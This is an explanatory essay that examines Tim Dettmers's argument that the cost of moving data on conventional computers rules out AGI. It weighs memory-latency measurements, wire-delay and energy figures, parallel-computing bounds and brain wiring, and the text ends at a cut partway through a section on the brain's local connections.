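# Do the physical limits of conventional computers rule out artificial general intelligence?

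## The claim and the hardware it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the range of things people can do. Most attempts to build one use very large numbers of ordinary digital computers. Some researchers argue that no number of them will be enough, because of physical limits on moving data. A computer has to move data to where it does arithmetic, which takes time and energy. Both grow with distance, so a larger memory, which takes up more space, is also slower.

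*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025) is the fullest statement of this argument. Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He is known for his work on quantisation, storing the numbers in a neural network with fewer bits so that there is less data to hold and move. He therefore spent years trying to reduce the bottleneck he writes about. Dettmers (2026) recalled that he gave up this work in August 2024, partly because he saw diminishing returns. His essay starts from the premise that computation is physical, and he criticises people who forecast AGI, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, for reasoning about it as if it were a pure idea.

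Dettmers's argument is about how fast, and at what price, a machine can bring data to its arithmetic units. It does not address whether logic can amount to thought, though the essay has been misread that way. In a Hacker News discussion, one reader took it to mean that a box of binary switches can only play back logic and so can never be intelligent. Others replied that Dettmers had not made that claim.

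### Processors, caches and main memory

A processor is a chip that carries out simple instructions, such as fetching a number, adding it to another, or storing the result. It contains billions of transistors, or microscopic electronic switches, and a clock signal divides its work into cycles. On the chips discussed here, a cycle lasts about half a nanosecond (half a billionth of a second). A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the same layout suits neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. This work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions or multiplications, and its rate is given in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

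A computer has to store the numbers between operations, and no memory is large, fast and close all at once. Designers therefore build a memory hierarchy, a series of layers that runs from small, fast and near to large, slow and far. The near layers are caches, which hold recently used data close to the arithmetic units. The L1 cache is the smallest and fastest, L2 is larger and slower, and many general-purpose processors have a still larger and slower L3. Main memory lies beyond the caches. On AI chips, it is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package.

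Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, timed these layers on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 for data centres and the RTX 5080 for gaming computers. They used a pointer chase, a test in which each memory location holds the address of the next one to read. The chip cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, so it cannot hide the delay by overlapping reads. The delay jumped each time the data outgrew a layer.

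| Layer | H100: size | H100: delay in cycles | RTX 5080: size | RTX 5080: delay in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 cache (one per processor block) | 256 KB | 30–40 | 128 KB | 30–40 |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | about 273 | 65 MB | about 358 |
| Main memory | 80 GB | about 659 | 16 GB | about 877 |

The H100's main memory holds about 300,000 times as much as one of its L1 caches and takes roughly twenty times as long to access. The RTX 5080 has a smaller main memory than the H100 but a longer delay. Jarmusch and colleagues attribute this to the type of memory chip, so speed does not depend on size alone.

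The delays in the table are latencies. Latency is the time between a request for a piece of data and its arrival, whereas bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. A connection can have both high latency and high bandwidth, like an oil pipeline that delivers a large volume every day although each barrel spends a week in transit. GPUs compensate for latency by keeping many requests in progress at once, which works as long as the program determines early enough which data it will need next. This method doesn't help when bandwidth is too low.

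Much of a modern GPU exists to hold and move data. One example is Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes two pieces of silicon that software treats as a single device, with a total of 208 billion transistors, 148 processor blocks, an L2 cache in four partitions and eight stacks of HBM. Chips and Cheese, in *Nvidia's B200*, measured an L1 cache delay of 39 cycles, or 19.6 nanoseconds. Each processor block also has 256 KB of "tensor memory", which keeps the intermediate results of matrix multiplication next to the units that need them and so reduces transfers to and from other memories.

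### Why the arithmetic units stand idle

The data an AI chip moves are mostly weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. According to SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA B200*, the chip has 180 GB of usable HBM, 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and a peak rate of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. These three figures are enough to show the problem Dettmers has in mind.

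Suppose a model's weights fill the chip's memory, which holds 180 billion of them at one byte each. To process a single input, the chip reads every weight once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Reading the weights at 8 terabytes per second takes 22.5 milliseconds, while the 360 billion arithmetic operations take 0.08 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so faster ones would not speed up the processing.

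Engineers deal with this by processing inputs together in a batch, so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them. This raises the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved, which is two in the example with a single input. The B200 can perform 4,500 trillion operations in the time it takes to move 8 trillion bytes, so it needs an arithmetic intensity of about 560 to keep its arithmetic units busy. A batch of about 280 inputs would achieve this. The calculation is only approximate for real models, which keep other data in memory besides their weights.

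Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. Engineers often report it as model FLOP utilisation (MFU). In this debate, low utilisation can be taken either as proof that memory is the obstacle or as a sign of inefficient software. Dettmers discussed his essay on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) with Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, who had written a rebuttal. Fu took the second view and argued that current systems leave a great deal of performance unused.

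Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into pieces of about a word each and passes them through two alternating kinds of layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each piece separately, and the attention layers combine each piece with information from distant ones.

### What counts as a conventional machine

Readers of the essay often describe its subject as "classical" computers. One Hacker News commenter restated the thesis as a problem with building AGI out of "classical computer architectures", in which larger caches are slower because they are physically farther away. The contrast with quantum computers that the word suggests is not the main point. In a forum comment, under a profile listing his occupation as PhD student, Dettmers wrote that as far as he knew the brain does no useful quantum computing. He also called the brain far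 denser in computation than any "classical computer" that anyone will ever design to run on about 20 watts.

Classical, or conventional, hardware here means digital machines that keep memory and arithmetic in separate places. This includes laptops, supercomputers and, despite their caches, GPUs. Everything such a machine works on has to pass through the connection between the two. Computer scientists call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a computer of this type in 1945. The notes to the MAD Podcast use the same term for Dettmers's case.

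Some hardware falls outside the definition. Dirk Bruere, in a comment under the essay (December 2025), objected that Dettmers had left out analog devices such as memristors, which Bruere expects to be orders of magnitude more efficient. A memristor is a component that stores a value as electrical resistance, so a circuit can multiply by that value without fetching it from memory elsewhere. An argument based on the distance between memory and arithmetic is much weaker for these devices, whether or not they prove as efficient as Bruere expects.

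### The argument in seven steps

Dettmers wrote an essay, not a proof, and it also covers particle physics, Chinese industrial policy and laundry folding. His argument, with the steps put in order, is as follows.

1. Useful computation has to bring data together. A machine must move information from far away into a local neighbourhood and combine it there with other information to produce something new.
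2. Moving data costs more as the distance grows. Dettmers holds that the cost of movement rises with the square of the distance, while the cost of local computation stays almost constant. His evidence is the cache hierarchy. L1, L2 and L3 use the same technology, and the larger caches are slower because they lie farther from the processor's core.
3. Arithmetic gets cheaper while memory gets relatively dearer. Smaller transistors help both, but they help arithmetic more. By his account memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s on one chip, which is ten million trillion operations per second, and would then have no memory able to keep it supplied.
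4. The transformer is already close to physically optimal. It combines the simplest way of computing locally with the simplest way of pooling distant information. Research may still improve the pooling, with diminishing returns.
5. GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. Dettmers dates the peak in performance per cost to about 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have lived off features that they can add only once, among them 16-bit arithmetic, special units for multiplying matrices, HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Better arrangement of whole racks and data centres still helps, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.
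6. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Each further step of the same size costs a multiple of the one before.
7. Therefore AGI will not happen.

The first three steps are about memory and distance. If they hold, they would hold even if chips were free. The claim about the transformer partly belongs with them, because Dettmers regards the design as a good solution to the problem of moving information. But it also includes a forecast that researchers won't find a much better design.

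The claim about GPUs mixes physics with economics. Dettmers gives physical reasons why the improvements should end, but he says that performance per cost has peaked, and that measure depends on price. The rule about exponential resources is entirely economic, and he means it to apply far beyond computing. He gives two reasons for it. The first is that matter takes up space, so people can pool physical resources only at a slowing rate. The second is that ideas overlap, so a new idea in a crowded field mostly refines an old one. His example is physics, where experiments on the fundamental laws now cost billions of dollars and often end inconclusively.

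Dettmers's conclusion about spending depends on both economic claims. He accepts that larger models trained on more data get better, and that each equal gain takes exponentially more computation. For years, he argues, GPUs also improved exponentially, and the two trends cancelled out, so steady spending bought steady progress. If GPUs have stopped improving, spending must grow exponentially to sustain the same progress. The essay's dates come from the claim about GPUs and its consequences for spending, not from the premises about memory.

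Dettmers also rejects the usual worry about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. The worry is that a machine as able as its designers would improve itself, and that each improved version would do the same in a runaway process. He argues that self-improvement uses up resources like any other improvement. A very capable machine would face the same exponential growth in resource needs, and GPUs, transformers and the software that serves them would already be near their limits. In his view, the machine could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not extend its limits.

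Dettmers also argues that food supply limits the number of neurons in a primate's brain, that cooking raised this limit for humans, and that pregnancy now sets it because a mother could not feed two larger brains at once. He concludes that digital computation is close to a similar limit. Readers replied almost immediately that the brain is itself a physical system and is generally intelligent.

### What the machine would have to do

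A conclusion about AGI depends on how the term is defined, and Dettmers defines it more broadly than most. He defines true AGI as able to do everything humans can do. That would require robots that can do economically meaningful physical work, which he describes as the largest part of the economy. He complains that people in the Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definitions and ignore the resources a machine would use.

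His case against that kind of AGI is mostly about the cost of data and the demand for robots, and has little to do with caches. He argues that robots learn according to scaling laws much like those of language models, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect and the world is too complex in its details. He also argues that factories already have specialised machines that a general-purpose robot would not beat, and that many of the remaining tasks are not worth automating. For example, nobody has solved the problem of a robot that stitches sleeves to a T-shirt, and he thinks solving it would not be worth much money. If he is right, AGI in his sense could fail to appear even if computer memory were instantaneous.

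Other definitions cover only cognitive abilities. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses human cognitive abilities as the measure and adds that academics have not agreed on what exactly would qualify. Whether AGI has already arrived therefore depends on the definition. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported Huang's declaration in September 2026, after OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs, which are conventional hardware. As Huang uses the term, AGI arrived within nine months of the essay in which Dettmers says it will never happen, but a model that cannot unload a dishwasher does not settle the matter under Dettmers's own definition.

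Dettmers does think AI is useful. A month after the essay, he published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, a guide to automating one's own work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. He advises that agents should write more than 90 per cent of all code and text, and he credits them with making his first year as a professor feel easy. He also reports failures, including more than 100 hours spent on an email system that turned out slower than Gmail. In the December essay, he already expected AI to spread everywhere, as computers and the internet had, and he advised companies to look for uses for it rather than race to build superintelligence.

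### Three meanings of "ruled out"

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still mean different things when they say that physics rules it out on conventional hardware.

People who say that physical limits rule out artificial general intelligence may mean that no conventional machine could ever be generally intelligent, however much money and time went into it. Proving this would require knowing the minimum computation that general intelligence needs, and then showing that no machine with separate memory and arithmetic can deliver it. Dettmers gives no figure for that minimum.

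They may instead mean that the machine could exist but would take more money or electricity than any company or state could supply. Whether this claim is true depends on prices, budgets and the efficiency gains engineers have yet to find, so the answer can change from one decade to the next.

Or they may mean only that AGI will not come soon, because present methods will stall within a few years and AGI will have to wait for better ones. This is a forecast, and events can refute it fairly quickly.

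If conventional computers can't physically support AGI, then nobody can build it on them at any price or by any date. But showing that AGI would be unaffordable or won't arrive by 2030 doesn't show that it is impossible, since a machine nobody can afford can still be physically possible, and one that isn't built by 2030 may be built later.

Dettmers uses the language of all three claims. His title, the heading "AGI Will Never Happen, and Superintelligence Is a Fantasy" and his talk of fundamental limits present AGI as impossible. His reasoning about exponential costs concerns affordability, as does most of what he writes about robots, where he complains that the unsolved problems are "economically unviable". In the passage on scaling, he forecasts that the industry has "maybe one, maybe two more years" of it left, which puts the end between December 2026 and December 2027. The reason he gives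 in the same sentence is that further improvement becomes "physically infeasible", so the forecast rests on a physical limit, although the surrounding paragraph is about rising costs. His closing summary lists physical constraints, exponential costs and limits already in view as joint reasons why AGI "as commonly conceived" will not happen.

Dettmers's readers on Hacker News divided along the same lines. One had expected the essay to argue that AGI would not come soon, and called it crazy when they saw the word "never". Another defended Dettmers by reading him as claiming only that current hardware and trends will not lead to AGI. On that reading, his argument would not cover a new architecture that escaped these problems. A third accepted the point about diminishing returns but thought "Will Never Happen" was too strong a conclusion.

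## Why larger memories are slower

Dettmers's premises about memory rest on geometry. The slowdown from enlarging a memory depends on the memory's shape and on the kind of wire that connects it to the arithmetic units.

### The square-root law

Suppose that every bit takes up the same small area on a flat chip, and that an arithmetic unit sits in the middle of a round memory. A disc of radius R has an area of πR², so a memory of N bits has a radius proportional to √N. The average distance from the centre to a bit is two-thirds of the radius, so it is also proportional to √N. A hundred times the capacity therefore means ten times the average distance. The distance would still grow in proportion to √N on a square chip, or with wires that run only at right angles, though the exact distances would differ.

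The rule assumes that a program is equally likely to need any of the bits. But most programs often return to data they have just used, which is why caches help.

Distances grow more slowly with capacity in a solid block of memory than in a flat one. A ball holds a number of bits proportional to the cube of its radius, so distance grows only as the cube root of the number of bits. If capacity rose a millionfold, distances would grow 100-fold in a ball and 1,000-fold in a disc. But a larger ball is harder to cool, because if every bit gives off the same amount of heat, the total grows with the ball's volume and can escape only through its surface. In a ball ten times as wide, each square millimetre of surface has to pass ten times as much heat. Once each square millimetre is passing as much heat as the cooling system can remove, the number of bits can grow only as fast as the surface area,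 so distance again grows as the square root of the number of bits.

This affects memory less than logic, because most stored bits are idle at any moment. Manufacturers already stack memory chips to make HBM. In *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022), a paper on the supercomputers that particle physicists need, Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues wrote that several layers of logic would shorten the average wire but require radical changes in manufacturing and cooling.

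Geometry limits bandwidth as well as latency. Markov (2014) pointed out in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that connections leave a chip through its perimeter or surface, while its capacity grows with its area or volume. If all connections leave at the edge, a flat memory with four times as many bits has only twice as much edge to send them through.

### How fast a signal travels along a wire

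Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, but signals on a chip are much slower because a transistor has to charge the whole wire before the far end registers a change. The wire's resistance limits the current, and its capacitance determines how much charge it absorbs. Both are proportional to the wire's length, and the delay is proportional to their product, so doubling the length of a plain wire quadruples the delay.

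Boyle (2017), in *Machines and Algorithms*, treats a wire as a metal rod of length L and radius r and finds that its delay is proportional to L²/r², apart from a logarithm that changes slowly. The delay depends only on the wire's proportions, so halving every dimension of a chip leaves the delay of each wire unchanged. The transistors get faster, so the wires account for a larger share of the total delay. Boyle, a physicist, helped design the part of IBM's BlueGene/Q supercomputer that fetches data ahead of time. In its slowest path, the wires and the transistors each accounted for about half the delay. Manufacturers have reduced wire delay by changing materials, such as by using copper wires and better insulators.

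Designers can also add repeaters, small amplifiers along the wire that pass on a fresh signal. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. If one millimetre has a delay of one unit, ten millimetres have a delay of 100 units. If repeaters divide those ten millimetres into one-millimetre pieces, the delay is ten units plus the time the repeaters take to switch. Each further millimetre adds the same amount, so the delay becomes proportional to the length.

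Repeaters take up space and use energy. Markov reported in 2014 that in high-performance chips they made up 50 to 80 per cent of all gates, the small circuits that carry out logical operations.

*On the Model of Computation* (Dally and Vishkin, 2022) is a debate about how programmers should measure the resources a computation uses. In it, William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, estimates that a signal on a current chip takes 400 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel one millimetre, and 16 nanoseconds to travel the 40 millimetres of wire between opposite corners of a large chip. The signal moves at less than a hundredth of the speed of light, but about twenty thousand times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres. On a chip with a cycle of half a nanosecond, the corner-to-corner trip takes 32 cycles.

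### The energy of moving a bit

In Dally's figures, the gap between arithmetic and data movement is larger for energy than for time. The energy figures are in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and all are for a pair of 32-bit numbers.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules | Compared with one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two numbers | 0.02 | 1 |
| Move them 1 mm on the chip | 1.9 | 95 |
| Move them 40 mm, corner to corner | 77 | 3,850 |
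| Send them off the chip | 320 | 16,000 |
| Fetch them from main memory | 1,300 | about 64,000 |

Moving one bit one millimetre takes about 0.03 picojoules, more energy than adding two whole numbers. Reading the storage cell itself uses almost none of the energy of a memory access. Dally estimated that accessing a 256-megabyte on-chip memory uses 58 picojoules, of which 57.4 go into sending signals to the cell and back.

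The energy gap between memory access and arithmetic is widest in specialised hardware. A general-purpose processor spends about 80 picojoules on an addition, because it also has to fetch and interpret the instruction, so a main-memory access uses only about 15 times as much energy as an addition. AI chips spread that overhead over many operations, so data movement accounts for a larger share of their energy use. Dettmers is right about the direction of this trend.

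Programmers can reduce the energy used to move data by choosing where to store it. Dally imagined a table of numbers spread over 16 chips with 256 processor cores each. Each core can add up the numbers in its own memory and pass on only the subtotal, or the system can scatter the numbers and the work at random. Both versions perform the same additions, but a random access uses about 680 picojoules and a local one 1.9. Sometimes a program can also avoid a transfer by recalculating a result. In Dally's example, a neural network needs an intermediate result a second time. Storing it outside the chip and reading it back takes 640 picojoules, while recomputing it takes about a sixteenth of that if it depends on 256 inputs.

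Uzi Vishkin, a computer scientist who wrote the other side of the debate, accepted this kind of accounting for specialised routines and accelerators. But he objected that parallel machines already have too few programmers because they are too hard to program, and that asking programmers to track distances was unlikely to bring them back.

None of these figures is a constant of nature. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, called Landauer's limit, and moving a bit one millimetre takes about ten million times as much. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on the square of the voltage. Markov put the lowest workable voltage at around 0.2 volts, a fifth of what chips used when he wrote. Running at that voltage would cut the energy by a factor of 25 but make the circuits slower.

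### Does the cost grow with the square of the distance?

Dettmers holds that the resources needed to move information grow with the square of the distance. The blog post *The AGI Mirage Fades in the Tropics* (2025) repeats this claim for both energy and time.

The square rule is wrong for energy. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance, and so to its length, whether or not the wire has repeaters. In Dally's figures, moving data 40 times as far takes about 40 times as much energy, rather than the 1,600 times as much it would take under the square rule.

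The claim about time is true of a plain wire, which is why designers add repeaters to long wires. Dally's figures for time also rise in proportion to distance. They are rules of thumb, not independent measurements at each length, but he uses them to build chips, and his proposed model of computation weights memory access in proportion to distance.

Signals take less time per millimetre over longer distances outside the chip, where there is room for thicker wires. Dally gives a delay of 6 nanoseconds per metre there. In the time a signal needs to cross a large chip from corner to corner, it could travel more than two and a half metres outside. Boyle and colleagues note that their analysis of wire delay does not apply to optical fibre. Much of the expense of fibre comes from the devices at either end that convert electrical signals to light and back. They estimate that an optical cable carrying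 100 gigabits per second costs around $1,000, compared with just under $100 for copper cable and a few cents for a copper track on a circuit board.

Two other quantities do grow with the square of distance. The first is the cross-section of a wire. For a longer wire to have the same delay as a short one without repeaters, its radius has to grow with its length, so its cross-section grows with the square of its length. Long, fast wires therefore take up so much space that a chip can have only a few of them. The second is the amount of memory within a given distance. Dettmers's evidence, the series of L1, L2 and L3 caches, concerns this second relation. But this relation is an advantage for the hardware, because a signal that travels twice as far can reach four times as much memory.

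A weaker version of his second premise holds. Moving data takes more resources over longer distances, while local arithmetic takes the same amount. The gap is already large at one millimetre, but it widens much more slowly with distance than he says.

### From 32 kilobytes to 32 megabytes

Measurements can test the square-root law. A 32-megabyte cache holds 1,024 times as much as a 32-kilobyte one, so if both use the same kind of memory cell, the larger one should be 32 times as slow.

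The two Nvidia GPUs that Jarmusch and colleagues timed both allow the same comparison, although neither has a pair of caches with exactly these sizes. The table below compares the growth in delay that the square-root law predicts with the measured growth.

| Step | Capacity grows by | Predicted growth in delay | Measured growth in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, L1 to L2 | 200 times | 14 times | 7–9 times |
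| RTX 5080, L1 to L2 | 520 times | 23 times | 9–12 times |
| H100, L2 to main memory | about 1,600 times | 40 times | 2.4 times |
| RTX 5080, L2 to main memory | about 250 times | 16 times | 2.4 times |

Between the two caches, the delay grows about half as much as predicted, because part of every access takes the same time regardless of distance. Even in a small cache, the chip has to work out the address, check whether the cache holds the data and read the cell. The law applies only to the additional travel time.

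According to Dally's figures, reading a small block of 8 kilobytes takes 0.3 nanoseconds, and a 256-megabyte memory adds 12 nanoseconds for a round trip of 30 millimetres. If distances grow with the square root of capacity, the round trip in a 32-megabyte memory is about 10.6 millimetres and takes 4.2 nanoseconds. In a 32-kilobyte memory it is a third of a millimetre and takes 0.13 nanoseconds. The travel times therefore differ by a factor of 32. Adding the 0.3 nanoseconds needed to read the block brings the totals to about 4.5 and 0.43 nanoseconds, so the larger memory takes only about ten times as long.

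The fixed part of the delay matters less as memories grow, so the total delay should come closer to the square-root law in larger memories of the same kind. But the step to main memory departs from the law far more than the step between caches, because main memory uses a different technology. A cache usually needs six transistors to hold a bit, while main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor, which take up much less area. The H100's main memory is also HBM, which consists of stacked layers connected by thousands of vertical metal rods. It holds 1,600 times as much as the L2 cache but covers far less than 1,600 times the area.

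Denser cells and stacking fit more memory within a given distance. Each new kind of cell provides that gain once, after which delay grows with capacity as before. Adding layers helps for as long as manufacturers can add and cool them.

### Data movement distance

Standard analysis of algorithms counts operations and treats all memory accesses alike. In *Beyond Time Complexity*, Smith, Goldfarb and Ding (2022) used the square-root law to account for data movement as well. Their measure, data movement distance, is based on the reuse distance of each access, which is the number of different memory locations the program has touched since it last used the same location, including that location. In the sequence a, b, b, c, a, the second access to b has a reuse distance of 1, and the second access to a has a reuse distance of 3.

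The measure assumes an idealised memory that keeps the most recently used data closest. Its layers are like concentric rings, so data with a reuse distance of d lie about √d away. A program's data movement distance is the sum of these square roots over all its accesses. For the two repeated accesses in the example, the sum is √1 + √3, or about 2.7.

To justify the square root, Smith and colleagues plotted the delays of two general-purpose processor designs, AMD's Zen 2 and Intel's Golden Cove, for data of up to about 2 megabytes. They found that square-root curves fit the general trend well, and they cite earlier work that found the same relation for the delay and energy of caches. The main argument for the square root is geometric, and the plot is weak evidence for the exact exponent. Each processor has only two or three levels of cache in that range, so its delays rise in very few steps,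 and other smooth curves could fit them about as well.

The measure can distinguish between algorithms that perform the same number of operations. Smith and colleagues applied it to several ways of multiplying matrices and found that some with equal operation counts differ in data movement by a factor that grows with the size of the matrices.

They also proved an upper limit relevant to Dettmers's argument. A program that performs f operations and uses g memory locations has a data movement distance of at most about f × √g. For a program that uses a million locations, the distance is at most about 1,000 times the number of operations, and it gets that high only if nearly every access goes to data the program has not used for a long time. Neural networks can stay far below this limit because they use most fetched data many times.

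### A limit on parallel machines

A machine can make up for slow memory access by doing many things at once, but distance limits that too. *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think* (Fisher, 1988) proves a lower bound on the time a parallel machine needs if its signals travel at a finite speed. In a survey of fundamental limits on computing, Markov found that most are too loose to affect any practical machine, but singled out Fisher's bound as reasonably tight.

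Suppose a machine is an unlimited d-dimensional grid of simple processors, and a signal takes one step to reach a neighbouring processor. After t steps, the answer at any one place can depend only on the roughly t^d processors within t steps of it. Each has had time for at most t steps of work, so at most about t^(d+1) steps of work can contribute to the answer. A job that requires T steps of work in total therefore takes the machine at least about T^(1/(d+1)) steps of time, however many processors it has.

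On a flat chip, where d is 2, this is the cube root of T, and in a solid machine, where d is 3, it is the fourth root. Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion steps would take at least about 10,000 steps on the flat chip and 1,000 in the solid machine. Markov called the gain from the third dimension "significant but not dramatic", and it would require an unlimited number of layers.

Fisher's result also applies to inputs and outputs. A job with I inputs takes at least about I^(1/d) steps, because the inputs take up space and signals from the farthest ones take time to arrive. On a flat chip, where d = 2, this is the square root of I, as in the square-root law.

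Fisher illustrated the result with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. Two matrices with n rows and n columns contain 2n² numbers, and the standard method multiplies them in about 2n³ operations. On a flat machine, both of Fisher's limits grow in proportion to n. In an abstract model where distance causes no delay, the time would grow only with the logarithm of n.

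Even so, chips could become much more parallel before reaching this limit. For n = 10,000, the job takes about two trillion operations. The cube root of that number is about 12,600, and a machine that finished in that many steps would perform around 160 million operations per step. Nvidia's B200 performs a little over two million per clock cycle at its peak rate. The comparison is rough because Fisher's bound leaves out constant factors.

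### Costs without a threshold

Delay grows with the square root of a flat memory's capacity, energy grows in proportion to distance, and Fisher's minimum time grows with the cube root of the work. All of this growth is polynomial, meaning that each quantity grows as a fixed power of size. Exponential growth, in which every further step multiplies the time or energy needed, would soon make larger machines impractical. Dettmers claims that progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources, but that doesn't follow from the geometry of memory. These laws don't imply a size at which a machine stops working or intelligence becomes impossible.

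Signal delay limits the size of a memory only when a machine must do a minimum amount of work before a deadline. Suppose a machine has a tenth of a second to respond and must make a thousand memory accesses, each dependent on the one before, so that each can take 100 microseconds. At Dally's 400 picoseconds per millimetre, a signal can travel 125 metres and back in that time. If the wires run at right angles, the area within reach is about three hectares. At the density Dally gives for on-chip memory, that area would hold some 80 petabytes, as much as the main memories of a million H100s.

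Nobody would build this machine, because three hectares of silicon would be too expensive and moving two numbers from its edge to its centre would use as much energy as 12 million additions. But the signals would arrive in time. The deadline is tighter for a training run, which has many more sequential steps and has to synchronise its chips across a data centre. To conclude from these laws that AGI is impossible, Dettmers would have to show that general intelligence needs so many dependent steps, over so much memory, that no conventional machine could finish them in time.

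## What the brain shows about these limits

Dettmers's premises about distance apply to any physical system that processes information, including the human brain. A Hacker News commenter wrote that the brain had already demonstrated general intelligence, so they did not see how physicality could be an argument against AGI.

### The existence proof

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an instance of it exists. Here it has two premises and a conclusion.

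1. The human brain is a physical system. It obeys the same laws as everything else, including any that limit the movement of information.
2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
3. Therefore the laws of physics permit general intelligence.

Dettmers accepts both premises. He writes that computation is physical in animals as well as in machines, and he defines AGI by what humans can do, so humans meet the definition automatically. The second premise doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because people can know that something exists without knowing how it works. This answers another commenter's objection that nobody knows what human intelligence is because science has not explained consciousness.

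Humans are generally intelligent, so an argument against AGI fails if its premises are equally true of brains. For example, a brain also has to bring together information from distant places, which takes more time and energy over longer distances. Those two facts therefore can't rule out general intelligence by themselves. An argument against AGI on conventional hardware needs at least one further premise that is true of the hardware but false of the brain.

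The brain's existence shows that physics permits general intelligence, but it does not show that conventional computers can achieve it. Similarly, birds prove that a body heavier than air can fly, but an engineer in 1850 still needed figures for a steam engine's weight and power to know whether it could lift an aeroplane. The brain's existence also does not show what AGI would cost or when it could be built, so it can refute only the claim that AGI is physically impossible on any hardware.

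### Slow signals and expensive wiring

The brain is also subject to the limits on moving data, so it can serve as evidence about them. Its signals are far slower than a computer's, and its wiring takes up a great deal of space and energy.

Neurons send electrical pulses along fibres called axons. The fastest axons are thick and have a fatty insulation called myelin. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives their speed as up to 120 metres per second. Thin axons without myelin are much slower. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of mice, gives a speed of about 0.2 metres per second for those in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. By Dally's figures, a signal on a chip travels at 2.5 million metres per second, about 12 million times as fast as a pulse in these thin axons.

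The speed of signals limits the size of a brain that has to act as a unit. AI Impacts calculated how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two points and back in under 10 milliseconds. With the fastest axons, the limit is 113 litres, the volume of a ball 60 centimetres across. With optical links, an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. At the speed of the thin axons in the mouse study, the limit would be a ball about a millimetre across.

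The longest delays in a human brain are between its two halves, or hemispheres. *Time is of the essence* (Ringo et al., 1994) estimates that a signal in an average myelinated fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel from one temporal lobe, at the side of the head, to the other. A half-second task therefore leaves time for at most 20 such crossings. *The brain timewise* (Hari and Parkkonen, 2015) uses the range of fibre thicknesses to estimate that crossing times between the hemispheres vary from 3 to 300 milliseconds.

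These delays shrink as people grow up. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) measured how long signals took to pass between areas of the cortex in 74 people and found that the delays kept falling until at least the age of 30.

Long connections also take up space. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons, their local wiring and most of the synapses that connect them. White matter consists mainly of long, myelinated axons. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites Zhang and Sejnowski's finding that, across 59 species of mammal, the volume of white matter grows as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23. Ten times as much grey matter therefore comes with about 17 times as much white matter. White matter has less than 7 per cent of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but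 nearly 80 per cent in whales and elephants.

Simple geometry gives a similar exponent. Suppose the number of long axons is proportional to the volume of grey matter, G, the axons all have the same thickness, and their length is proportional to the width of the brain, which is roughly proportional to G^(1/3). Their total volume is then proportional to G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3), an exponent of about 1.33.

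Later work has qualified the law. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and found no single relation that holds for all. Werbos and Wack report that white matter grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons in rodents, but almost in proportion to it in primates. They attribute the difference to cortical folding, which shortens the connections, and to larger primate brains having a smaller share of neurons with long connections. Larger brains therefore need more white matter per neuron, but how much more depends on their layout.

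The energy figures are less certain. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. Their 2021 journal version gives a ratio of 35. The change shows how much the result depends on assumptions, especially about which processes count as computation. They count the pulses that travel along axons as communication, and they note that earlier energy budgets divided the processes differently.

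Wonsuk Lee, who works for the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, takes the opposite view in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), writing that most of the brain's energy goes into computation, whereas data movement uses most of the energy in conventional machines. The two positions probably differ partly because they define computation differently. But Levy and Calvert base their view on an itemised energy budget, and their view also fits the brain's large volume of white matter. If they are even roughly right, the brain, like conventional machines, uses most of its signalling energy to move information.

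### Mostly local connections

No brain can place every neuron close to every other. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) worked out how many neurons could connect freely before signal delays became too long.

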